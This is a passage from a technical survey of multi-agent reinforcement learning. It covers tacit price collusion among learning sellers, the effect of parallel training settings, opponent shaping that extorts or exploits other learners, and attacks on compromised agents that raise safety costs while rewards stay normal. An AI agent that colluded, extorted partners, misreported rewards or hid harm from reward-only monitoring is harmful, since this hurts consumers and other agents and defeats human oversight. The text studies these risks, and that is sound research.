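With logit demand, soft actor-critic ended in collusion more than three times as often as PPO with free choice of price. Under limited capacity, the same PPO colluded in every run. A researcher who tested only one cell of this table could have concluded that learning agents usually collude or that they usually compete, depending on the cell.

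"Collusive" has a weaker meaning here than in a forced-deviation test. Deng and colleagues count a run as collusive if, in the last 10,000 rounds, the two sellers charge similar prices that are more than 5% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. This threshold is too low for some of the price grids. In the standard market, the competitive price is 0, the monopoly price is 0.5, and the 15 available prices are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The lowest price above zero is about 0.07. If both sellers charge it, neither can gain by undercutting, because the only lower price is zero. This is the competitive outcome on such a grid, but it counts as collusion because 0.07 is 14% of the way to the monopoly price. Some of the difference between the two versions of PPO may come from this misclassification.

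Deng and colleagues suggest that profits change more abruptly with price in the limited-capacity market, which makes learning harder. If so, the nearly universal high prices there are closer to the mistakes that Abada and Lambin describe than to collusion sustained by punishment. Forced price cuts would help distinguish the two.

PPO gives the most contradictory results. Deng and colleagues found it the least prone to collusion, while Friedrich and colleagues found it nearly twice as collusive as deep Q-learning. In a side experiment by Frick, PPO reached an index above 0.8 within about 5,000 rounds, but it charged high prices whatever the rival did. The studies used different markets and training details. Friedrich and colleagues, for example, found that PPO colluded more when it learned from each batch of experience more times. It is therefore risky to recommend PPO to a regulator as the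 safe choice based on one study.

The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* found little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning, the algorithm studied in most of these experiments, and for that reason cautions against reading too much into the results. Wider comparisons are therefore more useful, but every added algorithm, market and setting multiplies the number of runs.

### What faster simulation adds

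Researchers did not need accelerators to discover that pricing agents can collude. In 2020, three years before JaxMARL appeared, Calvano and colleagues tested every combination of 100 learning rates and 100 exploration rates, with 1,000 runs for each, for a total of ten million runs. They could do this because a round takes only a few calculations and changes one number in each seller's table. A faster simulator would have shortened such a study.

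Frick's deep learning agents update their networks after every round, which takes far more computation than calculating the two sellers' profits. A single experiment took too long for an exhaustive search over settings, so Frick sampled them at random. As a result, soft actor-critic has no equivalent of the 10,000-point map that exists for Q-learning.

Training many pairs of agents at once on the same chip could help with this, though a faster market simulator alone would hardly help. By a rough calculation, the networks and stored experience of 100 of Frick's pairs would take up less than 5 GB, so all the seeds of an experiment would fit on one of the workstation's two 24 GB graphics cards. The time saved would depend on how much of the card a single pair leaves idle. Each pair would still have to play its 50,000 rounds in order, because splitting the rounds among parallel markets could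 change what the agents learn.

Without this kind of parallel training, deep learning experiments have often been small. In *By Fair Means or Foul*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024) used the RLlib library to test PPO and deep Q-learning with three and five sellers. They ran each setting five times, for 90 runs in total, and found high prices throughout. Five runs per setting are too few to show whether collusion is somewhat rarer with five sellers than with three.

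The sweeps by Friedrich and colleagues are closer to what fast simulation makes practical. Testing ten values of one setting takes 800 runs, with 40 pairs per value for each of the two algorithms, and they varied many settings. They used a computing cluster, so they could have run these experiments without fast simulation, though less conveniently. Fast simulation makes a larger difference for a group with a single machine.

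Testing remedies takes even more runs because each remedy requires training new agents. Banerjee trained 100 pairs in the ordinary logit market and another 100 in a market where some buyers commit in advance to a seller that undercuts deeply enough. The commitment protects that seller's sales while its rival retaliates. Prices fell from 11.75% to 6.23% above the competitive level. This is because undercutting became worthwhile: a forced price cut that was unprofitable in the ordinary market was profitable with the buyers' commitments. Testing whether the remedy also works against PPO or soft actor-critic, or with four sellers, would require training hundreds more sets of agents.

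Even with faster hardware, collusion is harder to measure in complicated markets. A collusion index requires a competitive price and a monopoly price, and in a complicated market nobody may know them. Adding a stock limit ruled out the usual formulas, so Friedrich and colleagues had to search for both prices numerically. Their solver can miss the best solution, so they ran it from several starting points to reduce that risk.

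Mohl and colleagues built a simulator of a realistic stock exchange, where several market makers could learn to collude by keeping the difference between their buying and selling prices wide, but they did not test this. They trained one market maker together with one execution agent, so the market maker had no learning competitor to collude with. It learned to trade very rarely and still lost a little money on average.

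The simulator can already train ten market makers at once, but a collusion experiment would first need market makers that trade profitably and an estimate of how narrow the gap between their buying and selling prices would be under competition. Collusion could also look more profitable than it would be on a real exchange, because the traders behind the recorded orders can't go elsewhere when the learning agents raise their prices.

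## How parallel training changes what agents learn

Two PPO agents that usually learn to keep prices high can learn to compete instead if they play many episodes in parallel before each update, a number researchers normally raise to speed up training. In the main experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, the agents played 1,000 episodes and updated their policies after each one, and PPO's collusion index averaged 0.43. When the researchers ran a very large number of episodes in parallel, prices fell to the competitive level early in training and stayed there. In a test episode afterwards, the agents competed in every round, though imperfectly.

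A researcher who used the fast setting from the start could have concluded that PPO doesn't collude in this market. But the evidence for the effect is thin. Friedrich and colleagues plot only one pair of agents and don't state how many episodes they ran in parallel, so it's unclear how often the effect occurs or how many parallel episodes it takes to produce it.

### Why the agents competed

Friedrich and colleagues begin their explanation early in training, when each agent's rival still sets prices almost at random. In the simple market with prices of 2, 3 and 4, charging 2 against a random rival earns a seller an average of 16.7 a round, while charging 3 earns 15 and charging 4 earns 6.7. A low price is the best reply if the rival's prices don't depend on the seller's own. This fits the early fall in prices in the main experiment.

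Collusion can begin once an agent learns that its price affects what the rival charges next. With one episode per update, the agent learns from a single sequence in which, for example, it raises its price in round 6, the rival follows in round 7, and both earn more from then on. With many parallel episodes, the rival uses the same policy in each, but that policy is partly random, so the episodes differ. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the agent probably can't infer the rival's underlying policy from this mixture, so it learns the competitive best reply.

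This is puzzling, because more data normally makes a pattern easier to detect. If the rival follows 60% of price rises, a thousand episodes show this far more clearly than one. Another possibility is that the large batch removes randomness that collusion needs to start. With one episode per update, both sellers learn from the same accidental sequence of prices. If both happen to charge more than usual and earn more, both updates raise prices, and the pair can drift away from the competitive level. These accidents average out when each update uses thousands of episodes.

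The other tests by Friedrich and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether collusion needs randomness. Agents competed more at low learning rates, which is consistent with that idea because low learning rates also reduce the influence of any one episode. But splitting each batch into more, smaller *minibatches*, the portions of data that PPO uses for each network update, made the updates noisier and reduced collusion.

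The agents may also have had too few updates. If the total stayed at 1,000 episodes, playing 100 in parallel would leave only 10 updates, and training could end before prices began to rise. Friedrich and colleagues report that prices fell quickly and never moved again, which suggests the run was longer than that, but they don't report a comparison with the number of updates held constant.

### Larger batches and fewer updates

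The number of updates in a training run is

updates = S / (N × K)

where S is the total number of environment steps, N the number of parallel environments, and K the *rollout length*, the number of steps each environment runs between updates. For a run of 10 million steps, this gives:

| Parallel environments | Rollout length | Steps per batch | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 16,384 | 610 |
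| 1,024 | 128 | 131,072 | 76 |
| 4,096 | 128 | 524,288 | 19 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 16,384 | 610 |

The first three runs use the same number of steps but differ widely in how many times the agents can change their policies. In a market, they also differ in how many times each seller can react to what the other has learned.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* treats the number of parallel environments as a confounding factor for this reason. The paper compares 64 with 256 parallel copies of a maze, using five seeds and the same total number of steps. Agents generally did better with 256 copies, even though they were updated fewer times. If two methods were compared using different numbers of copies, this improvement could be mistaken for better memory. The paper recommends choosing one number of copies for each environment and using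 it for every algorithm.

In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) varied the number of environments while keeping the batch size fixed. They trained PPO on ten Atari games for 100 million steps with five seeds, collecting each batch from either 8 environments for 128 steps or 128 environments for 8 steps. Both arrangements give batches of 1,024 steps and about 97,700 updates. The agents scored higher with 128 environments.

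The likely reason is that 128 short stretches of play cover more situations than 8 long ones, in which neighbouring steps are very similar. With more environments, the networks also had fewer inactive neurons and smaller weights, which are signs of *plasticity* (the ability to keep learning new things). The gains were small for PQN, a form of Q-learning that learns from fresh batches, so the advantage may not carry over to other algorithms. Mayor and colleagues caution that too many environments can give the network conflicting signals.

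More varied data also protected the Atari agents against overfitting. Training on each batch eight times instead of four lowered their scores, but doubling the number of environments made up for the loss. In the pricing market, training on each batch more times increased collusion. Friedrich and colleagues think overfitting to a familiar opponent may be one reason agents collude. If they are right, the variety that helps Atari agents could remove the collusion that a pricing experiment is meant to measure.

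### When every environment restarts at once

Shortening the rollouts, as in the last row of the table, restores the number of updates but can leave each batch covering only a small part of the episode. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) studies this problem on robotics tasks, including one where a robot arm stacks one cube on another. An episode lasts 100 steps, and 4,096 copies each run for 8 steps between updates. If all copies start together, the first batch contains only steps 1 to 8, the second only steps 9 to 16, and so on. The copies restart after about 13 updates, and by then the policy may have lost some of what it learned about the opening steps.

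Bharthulwar and colleagues remedy this by starting the copies at different points of the episode. They first run each group of copies for a different number of steps, so every batch contains early, middle and late steps. They tested this in a simple artificial task with 200-step episodes and 5-step rollouts, where the copies take 40 updates to get through an episode. The agent's accuracy rose quickly and stayed high with staggered resets, whereas it repeatedly fell and recovered with ordinary ones.

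On the cube task, staggered resets helped more when rollouts were shorter. With 8-step rollouts, PPO needed 35.8 million steps to reach a 75% success rate with ordinary resets and 16.2 million with staggered ones. With 16-step rollouts, it needed 18.5 and 17.2 million, and with rollouts as long as the episode, staggering made no difference. These results come from three seeds per setting. In the main comparisons, which used ten seeds, staggered resets sped up learning on most tasks but not for a walking humanoid. Walkers fall at unpredictable times, so their episodes become staggered even with ordinary resets.

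Synchronised resets can also cancel the benefit of a faster simulator. On the cube task, training stopped getting faster beyond about 1,024 environments. When a humanoid robot had to carry a box to a table, training took much longer with 6,144 environments than with fewer. With staggered resets, training time kept falling as environments were added, up to the largest number tested.

This problem can't explain the competitive sellers, because their batches contained whole episodes. But it could easily arise if someone shortened the rollouts to speed up the experiment. With 5-round rollouts in the 20-round market, one batch would cover only the first five rounds and another only the last five, when the deep Q-learning agents tended to cut their prices. The measured level of collusion could then depend on where in the cycle training stopped.

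### Keeping to a safety limit with short rollouts

Short rollouts cause particular trouble when a safety rule applies to a whole episode. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) trained simulated robots to reach goals while spending at most 25 of an episode's 1,000 steps in hazard zones. They ran 2,000 environments for 10 steps between updates. If all the environments reset together, episodes finish only once every 100 updates. In between, the algorithm has to rely on the number of hazard-zone steps in the last completed episodes, which were mostly run with older policies.

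Across eight seeds, the CPO algorithm's average cost ended at 55 for a simple point-shaped robot and 66 for a car, both more than twice the limit. Much of the excess came from how the experiment collected its data, although a researcher could easily blame the algorithm.

Lim and Yoo therefore staggered the resets. They divided the 2,000 environments into 100 groups of 20, so that each group covered a different 10-step segment of the episode. Adding up the groups' average costs gives an estimate for a complete episode at every update:

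estimated cost = average cost in segment 1 + … + average cost in segment 100

If the average cost per segment is 0.27, for example, the estimate is 27. With these estimates, the two robots' costs fell to 27 and 29, close to the limit but still above it. Lim and Yoo then added a safety margin, so that the algorithm aimed for

estimated cost + β + ε ≤ 25

The term β allows for chance error in the estimate, and ε allows for the robots having reached their current positions under older policies. With both terms, the average cost was about 14 for each robot, but the point robot's reward fell from 14.6 to 7.6.

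With more environments, the margin reduced reward less. One part of β is 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(E − 1)), where E is the number of environments, R is the most that one environment can add to the estimate before averaging (here 1,000), and δ is the accepted probability of error (0.05). This part is 4.3 with 2,000 environments and 1.1 with 8,000. With 8,000 environments, the costs were about 21. The point robot's reward reached 18.8, compared with 21.2 without a margin.

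When Lim and Yoo tested the two terms separately, β accounted for most of the improvement and ε had little effect. A version that used a neural network to predict costs was less reliable and still exceeded the limit with 8,000 environments. For the same number of steps, massively parallel training generally earned less reward than training on complete episodes in a few environments. But it reached high rewards in fewer hours, and training time is usually what matters when the simulator is fast.

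### One million environments

In the largest experiment of this kind, parallel training had a strong benefit. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) studied why PPO often stops improving long before it reaches the best possible score. They compare each update to a step towards a target seen through noise, since a batch shows only roughly which direction improves the policy. If the steps are too large, the policy jumps back and forth around a good solution without settling.

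They tested this on 512 simulated robot bodies. After training had stalled, they held the policy closer to its earlier versions, which made each update smaller. Learning resumed immediately, and performance reached the same level as in runs that had used smaller updates throughout. When they allowed larger updates again, performance fell back. The stall therefore can't have been caused by permanent damage to the network.

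Adding parallel environments makes each update less noisy, because it uses more data, but also makes the policy change less for a given amount of experience. Beukman and colleagues tried this in Kinetix, a collection of randomly generated physics puzzles. With the usual 2,048 environments, progress stopped after fewer than ten billion steps, and performance later declined. With 1,048,576 environments on 128 GPUs, the agent kept improving up to a trillion steps. At 256 steps per environment per update, a trillion steps gives about 3,700 updates with the larger number of environments, compared with 1.9 million with the usual number. Making fewer updates with more data in each clearly worked better here, although there were only three seeds per setting.

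Researchers can handle the extra data from parallel environments by dividing each batch into more minibatches or by making each minibatch larger. Beukman and colleagues recommend adding minibatches while keeping their size and the learning rate fixed. To save time in the million-environment run, they compromised by using 32 times as many minibatches, each 16 times as large, and a learning rate four times as high. Keeping the original number of minibatches gave much worse results.

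Minibatch size can change how algorithms compare. An earlier study of robot hands compared PPO with a newer method, SAPG, using 24,576 environments and minibatches of 98,304 steps. When Beukman and colleagues reran its code with minibatches of 16,384, both methods improved and PPO closed part of the gap with SAPG. Minibatch size could similarly mislead a safety researcher comparing how often agents trained with two different algorithms collude.

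All these experiments have a fixed goal, so a higher score means training has improved. Two sellers have no such common target, because each one's best policy depends on the other's. If a pair of sellers needs random fluctuations to move from competitive prices to collusion, the precise updates that help in Kinetix would keep the pair competitive. Beukman and colleagues also limit their conclusions to tasks with frequent rewards, and say that tasks requiring a lot of exploration need more study. Learning to collude may well be such a task, because raising prices is profitable only if the rival also raises its own.

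### Adding seeds instead of episodes

Using the accelerator to train more seeds causes none of these changes. If 1,024 pairs of sellers train at once, each pair still learns from one episode per update, as in the original experiment.

Training many networks together can still produce small numerical differences, because the chip may add numbers in a different order. The resulting rounding errors can grow during training until a seed ends differently than it would have if trained alone. This shouldn't change the overall share of seeds that collude, because there is no reason to expect rounding errors to favour collusion or competition. A researcher can check by training a few hundred seeds in small groups and comparing the share that collude with the share in the large batch.

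But if one run takes a week because the agents need billions of steps, running more seeds won't shorten it, and the researcher may have to use more parallel environments within each run.

### Testing whether the setting matters

Choosing one number of parallel environments and using it throughout, as the study of partial observability recommends, makes a comparison between algorithms fairer. It doesn't reveal whether the behaviour depends on that number. For this, researchers have to vary it deliberately, as they would vary the number of sellers. Because the number of steps, the number of updates and the rollout length are linked, a single comparison isn't enough. For the 20-round pricing market, a suitable experiment would be:

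| Condition | Experience per update | Updates | Total rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 episode of 20 rounds | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Same rounds | 100 episodes of 20 rounds | 10 | 20,000 |
| Same updates | 100 episodes of 20 rounds | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Same rounds and updates | 10 staggered pieces of 2 rounds | 1,000 | 20,000 |

If the agents compete under "same rounds" but collude under "same updates", the parallel setting gave them too little opportunity to learn to collude. If they compete under both, the large batch itself probably prevents collusion. The "same updates" condition uses a hundred times as much experience, so it would be wise to continue some of the original runs to 2,000,000 rounds as well. The last condition keeps both totals fixed, but its two-round rollouts barely leave a rival time to respond, which could itself cause competitive prices.

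Researchers also have to choose how to scale the minibatches. Friedrich and colleagues train their PPO agents by splitting each batch into 10 minibatches and going through it 20 times, which makes 200 adjustments to the network per update. With 100 parallel episodes, a researcher can keep the 200 adjustments and make each minibatch 100 times larger, or keep the minibatch size and make 20,000 adjustments. Readers can't tell these experiments apart if a paper reports only the total number of steps. The paper should also give the number of parallel environments, rollout length, number of updates, minibatch size and number of passes, and say whether the resets were staggered.

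Distinguishing a prevalence of 36% from 26% would take about 330 runs per condition, or about 1,320 across all four. This is practical for such small agents if many seeds run in parallel.

If the prevalence of collusion depends on the number of parallel episodes, the researcher has to decide which number best matches the real market. A shop that adjusts its prices after each day's sales is closer to training with one episode per update. An airline that trains a single pricing policy on thousands of flights is closer to the parallel setting, although its flights and competitors would vary more than copies of one simulated market. Evidence that collusion disappears with large batches might therefore apply to the airline but not to the shop.

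## Testing cooperation, manipulation and attack in populations of learners

Unlike pricing agents, which do harm when they learn not to undercut each other, agents that share a fishing ground do harm when they fail to limit their catch. Researchers study this lack of restraint in *social dilemmas*, games in which selfish behaviour benefits the individual but leaves the whole group worse off.

### From a single choice to a shared harvest

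The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example. Research on learning agents often uses these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons to defect. One is greed, because defecting against a cooperator earns 0 instead of −1. The other is fear, because cooperating with a defector earns −3 instead of −2. Two ordinary learners usually end up defecting and get −2 each, although both could have had −1 by cooperating.

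In a *sequential social dilemma*, agents move around a world for many steps, and cooperation is a pattern of behaviour, not a single action. One example is the open version of Commons Harvest in *SocialJax*, where each of seven agents earns a point for every apple it picks. With at least three apples nearby, an empty spot has a 2.5% chance per step of growing a new one, so the average wait is 40 steps. The wait is 200 steps with two apples nearby and 1,000 with one. With none, nothing grows back, so an agent that takes the last apple in a patch earns one point and destroys the patch for everyone.

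To check that their worlds are dilemmas, Guo and colleagues trained some agents on a reward shared by the whole group and others only on their own rewards. They then mixed these cooperators and defectors in different proportions for 30 episodes. In the open harvest, a single defector was enough to ruin the others' returns, because it took the apples that the cooperators had left to keep the patches alive. When walls divided the apples between two rooms, it took more than one defector to do this. In Clean Up, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, and keeping it that clean takes at least three cooperators. Once enough agents are cleaning, another agent does better by picking apples.

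The cooperators had trained only with other cooperators, so the test shows how a group copes with a defector when it has never encountered one. Agents that had trained alongside a few defectors might have learned to respond to them.

### Cooperation in *SocialJax*

The table shows the average return in all nine environments after PPO training, first with individual rewards and then with a common reward for the whole group.

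| Environment | What cooperation involves | Individual reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Leaving the other player's coins | 39 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | Leaving apples so that more grow | 67 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | The same, in two rooms that an agent can guard | 71 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | The same, but guarding a room takes two agents | 69 | 342 |
| Clean Up | Cleaning the river | 0 | 970 |
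| Coop Mining | Mining gold together instead of iron alone | 446 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | Eating mushrooms that reward the others | 232 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | Giving away tokens, which triples their number | 105 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Collecting "cooperate" tokens | 144 | 227 |

Agents with a common reward no longer face a dilemma, so the last column shows roughly what a group could earn, not what selfish agents learn to do. The individual-reward column would apply to agents from competing companies unless someone changed their incentives.

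Guo and colleagues also tried partial sharing, in which each agent keeps part of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Clean Up had its highest return, 1,780, when another agent's point was worth half as much to an agent as its own. With seven agents, this means each keeps 25% of its reward and gives 12.5% to each of the others. Full sharing may have done worse because it makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions helped. In the open harvest and Gift Refinement, full sharing worked best.

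Another method penalises an agent when the ratio of the others' rewards to its own departs from a target, expressed as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic). In Clean Up, the return was 0.02 at 0°, 51 at 45° and 1,411 at 90°, so moderate concern for others achieved very little.

The altruistic agents also show that a cooperation score can be misleading. In the open harvest, Guo and colleagues measure cooperation by the number of apples left on the map. The altruistic group left about 38, while PPO agents with a common reward left about 24. But the altruists' return was only 255, compared with 420 for the PPO agents, because they left apples for others that nobody picked.

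Guo and colleagues also tested two algorithms that combine information from all agents during training. MAPPO, a version of PPO, did well in Clean Up and Mushrooms but was less stable. VDN, a form of Q-learning, beat selfish PPO in several environments but did poorly in the harder ones.

The paper doesn't state how many seeds it used. The listed settings for Clean Up give one, but the paper reports standard deviations for the partial-sharing results and mentions variation across seeds, which implies several. The number matters because the return of 1,780 had a standard deviation of 340, and the next higher level of sharing averaged 1,310 with a standard deviation of 410. If each average came from three seeds, the difference could easily be due to chance.

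The size of the payoffs can also affect whether an incentive works. Altmann and colleagues tested LIO, a method in which agents learn to reward each other for helpful actions. LIO produced cooperation with the payoffs in the first table but not with rescaled payoffs, although greed and fear were still present. Their own method, DRIVE, has agents exchange reward differences. Suppose A defects and earns 0 while B cooperates and averages −3. A reports its 0, and B replies with the difference, −3. The algorithm adds this to A's reward and subtracts it from B's, so A ends up with −3 and B with 0. Exploiting B is now worse than cooperating, and multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change that. But DRIVE relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully, so a safety test should include some agents that misreport them.

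### Opponent shaping and its nested training runs

*Opponent shaping* trains an agent to influence what other agents learn. In an early method, LOLA, the agent calculates how its behaviour will affect the opponent's next learning step, which requires knowing the opponent's learning rule. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed this requirement with M-FOS, which treats the opponent's learning process as a game of its own:

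1. A new opponent starts with a random policy.
2. The shaper and the opponent play an episode, and the opponent updates its policy as usual.
3. They repeat this many times, and the shaper can change its behaviour between episodes.
4. The learning algorithm updates the shaper based on its total reward over all these episodes, and the process starts again with a new opponent.

Each outer episode therefore contains an opponent's whole training process. In the prisoner's dilemma, one outer episode has 100 opponent updates, and Lu and colleagues ran 4,096 episodes in parallel, for a total of 409,600 updates. They also tried a genetic algorithm that keeps the best of 2,048 candidate shapers. With 128 opponents per candidate, one generation takes 2,048 × 128 × 100, or about 26 million, opponent updates. This is practical only because the opponent's policy consists of a few probabilities, and the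 program can calculate the expected rewards exactly without playing the game.

In the Coin Game, a version of Coins on a small grid, the agents do have to play. An outer episode consists of 16 inner episodes of 16 steps, with 512 games in parallel:

16 × 16 × 512 = 131,072 environment steps

If training a shaper took 1,000 outer episodes, training 100 independent shapers would require 13.1 billion game steps. Rutherford and colleagues measured the original Coin Game at 20,000 steps per second and 10,000 copies of their JAX version at a combined 40 million. The simulation would therefore take 7.6 days with the original game or five and a half minutes with the JAX copies. These times exclude learning. Training each shaper would also require 16,000 updates to opponents' networks, which a faster game doesn't speed up.

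Opponent shaping can require much more experience in larger games. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived an upper bound on how much experience a variant of M-FOS needs to come close to the best possible shaping. The bound is exponential in the number of agents and in the size of the inner game's state and action spaces, though a particular game may require far less experience.

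### Cooperation or extortion

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS cooperated with copies of itself and exploited ordinary learners:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.98 | −1.98 | −3.96 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 | −2.02 |
| M-FOS and an ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2.65 |

Against M-FOS, the ordinary learner did worse than it would have by defecting in every round, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS began by playing tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and so rewards cooperation. Once the learner was cooperating, M-FOS alternated between an extortion-like strategy and defection. The learner updated in steps too small to reach the best reply before M-FOS changed strategy again.

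Total reward does not show this harm, because −2.65 is better than the −3.96 of two ordinary learners. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a similar Coin Game result too favourably when it says that M-FOS guides an ordinary PPO agent "toward socially optimal cooperation". The PPO agent did learn to pick up more of its own coins, but it scored −24.62 while M-FOS scored 44.26. Two PPO agents playing each other had scored 4.25 each, so "exploitation" would be more accurate.

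Cooperation between M-FOS agents also depended on the training schedule. Lu and colleagues first trained the agents against ordinary learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents, because training M-FOS agents together from the start tends to be unstable. They ran each experiment ten times, which is too few to rule out a failure that occurs in a fifth of runs.

Two shapers can also badly harm each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and both lose 100 if neither swerves. LOLA tends to drive straight to make the opponent swerve. This earned it 0.94 against an ordinary learner, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 against each other.

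The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes how shaping can induce cooperation but can also be used to extort others. Lu and colleagues suggest using M-FOS to shape trading models, recommendation systems and other systems that learn from real-world data, which would let whoever controlled the shaper decide what those systems learned.

### Shaping in the STORM grid-worlds

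*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended shaping to larger worlds with a simpler method called Shaper. JaxMARL includes such worlds under the name STORM. Agents with a limited view of an eight-by-eight grid collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one agent hits another with a beam, the two play a matrix game such as the prisoner's dilemma, and each agent's coins determine the probability of its moves. An agent with one cooperate coin and three defect coins has a 25% chance of cooperating.

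In the grid-world prisoner's dilemma, Shaper benefited its partner, earning 22.44 per episode while the partner earned 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two ordinary learners. In the Coin Game, the same method exploited its partner, earning 4.63 while the partner earned −3.35.

Shaper produced cooperation in the grid-world by picking up almost all the coins early on, especially the defect coins. Its partner could then collect only cooperate coins, earned some reward from them, and learned to prefer them. The partner ended up better off, but only because Shaper had taken away its alternatives.

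Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when the partner suddenly stops learning, by freezing its policy after two episodes of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Shaper switched to exploiting the fixed policy and defected even against a partner that always cooperated. A test of cooperation among learning agents may therefore not predict how they behave after deployment if some of them no longer learn.

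The grid-world and Coin Game results are averages over 100 seeds. Khan and colleagues evaluated trained, frozen shapers against newly initialised partners, so the seeds appear to be 100 partners, not 100 separately trained shapers. If so, the results show how reliably a shaper influences new partners, but not how often training produces an exploitative shaper.

### Newer methods without the inner training run

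Some newer methods avoid the nested training runs. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses Advantage Alignment, which changes how PPO scores an action. PPO normally uses the action's *advantage*, which is how much better it turned out than expected. Advantage Alignment adds a term for every other agent:

own advantage + βγ × (sum of own past advantages) × (other agent's advantage)

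Here β sets the strength of the effect, γ is the discount rate, and older advantages count for less in the sum. Suppose βγ is 0.5 and an action gives the other agent an advantage of 1. The action gets a bonus of 1 if the agent's own past advantages add up to 2, and a penalty of 1 if they add up to −2. The agent therefore learns to help others when it has done well and to harm them when it has done badly. The method works with more than two agents and needs no separate training process for each outer episode.

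In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models against varied partners. These models can adapt to a partner within an episode without changing their weights, and this adaptation replaces the inner training run. This adaptation also made the agents vulnerable to extortion. When both agents could shape each other through extortion, the mutual pressure led them to cooperate. An agent trained only to exploit could presumably use the same vulnerability.

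*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) sets three goals for an agent that learns only from its own reward: sustain cooperation, resist exploitation, and induce cooperation in a partner that would otherwise defect. These are better criteria than total reward. Against ordinary learners, M-FOS resists exploitation and induces cooperation but does not sustain it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends opponent shaping to language models, where each inner update takes far more compute.

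### When a few agents are compromised

A few faulty or hostile agents can also disrupt a group after training has ended. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied groups trained to complete a task while keeping a safety cost low. They disturbed what some of the agents observed by a small, limited amount. The table shows the results for a simulated robot hand controlled by six agents, three of them compromised:

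| Training method | Normal reward | Reward under attack | Normal cost | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 | 538 | 66 | 130 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 619 | 627 | 0 | 21 |
| WCMASAC | 633 | 635 | 7 | 26 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 | 552 | 27 | 47 |

Safety costs rose in all four groups while rewards stayed slightly above normal, so anyone monitoring only rewards would have missed the problem. The defector in the open harvest, by contrast, would have been obvious from the other agents' falling rewards. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise monitoring safety costs as well, for example by comparing predicted and observed costs.

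Harm generally increased with the number of compromised agents. For MAPPO-Lag, the cost was 8 with one, 11 with two and 21 with three. Zhu and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how much a single step of attack can increase the cost. The bound grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, so it is nine times as high for three as for one, whereas the measured cost over a whole episode was only 2.6 times as high.

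Random disturbances of the same size did much less harm to some groups. With three agents affected, MAPPO-Lag's cost stayed at zero and WCMASAC's rose only from 7 to 8. A fast simulator makes it easy to run millions of tests with random faults, but such tests could have made these two groups look safer than they were. The targeted attack took about 0.6 seconds of computation per step, so a million steps in sequence would take about a week, and a faster simulator would barely shorten that. Zhu and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the trained policies, so their results show how badly a group can fail but don't measure how often ordinary faults would cause such a failure.

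### Many small worlds or one large world

Ten thousand copies of a battle between two teams of five contain 100,000 units, but no unit meets more than nine others. Studying how a large population behaves requires more agents in each world, which can make the simulation much slower.

In the speed tests by Rutherford and colleagues, a StarCraft-like battle of 27 units against 30 ran 14 times slower than one of five against five when each was run with 10,000 copies, though it has only 5.7 times as many units. One likely reason is that each unit observes all the others within its sight range, and the number of observer–target pairs rises 35-fold, from 90 with ten units to 3,192 with 57. With a single copy, which leaves much of the chip idle, the larger battle was only 3.6 times slower.

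Other worlds scale better with the number of agents. When Guo and colleagues increased the number of agents in the open harvest from 7 to 20, throughput fell only from 790,000 to 780,000 steps per second. It probably helps that each agent sees the same 11-by-11 area however many others there are. Clean Up ran about twice as fast with 20 agents as with 7, so the 7-agent and 20-agent tests may have differed in some other way. Both teams measured speed with random actions, so the figures exclude the time that more agents would add to training.

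The extra agents are essential when the outcome depends on the make-up of the population. Pairs of selfish learners typically converge to mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) shows that selfish learners can reach cooperation in a population where some learn faster than others and everyone learns from playing the whole population. Simulating separate pairs would not reveal this effect, however many pairs were run.

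Experiments on partner choice also need a larger population, because agents can avoid a defector only if there is someone else to play with. Experiments on how many defectors or compromised agents a population can tolerate need one too. One compromised agent in six is 17% of the group, so a six-agent experiment can't test what happens at 2%.

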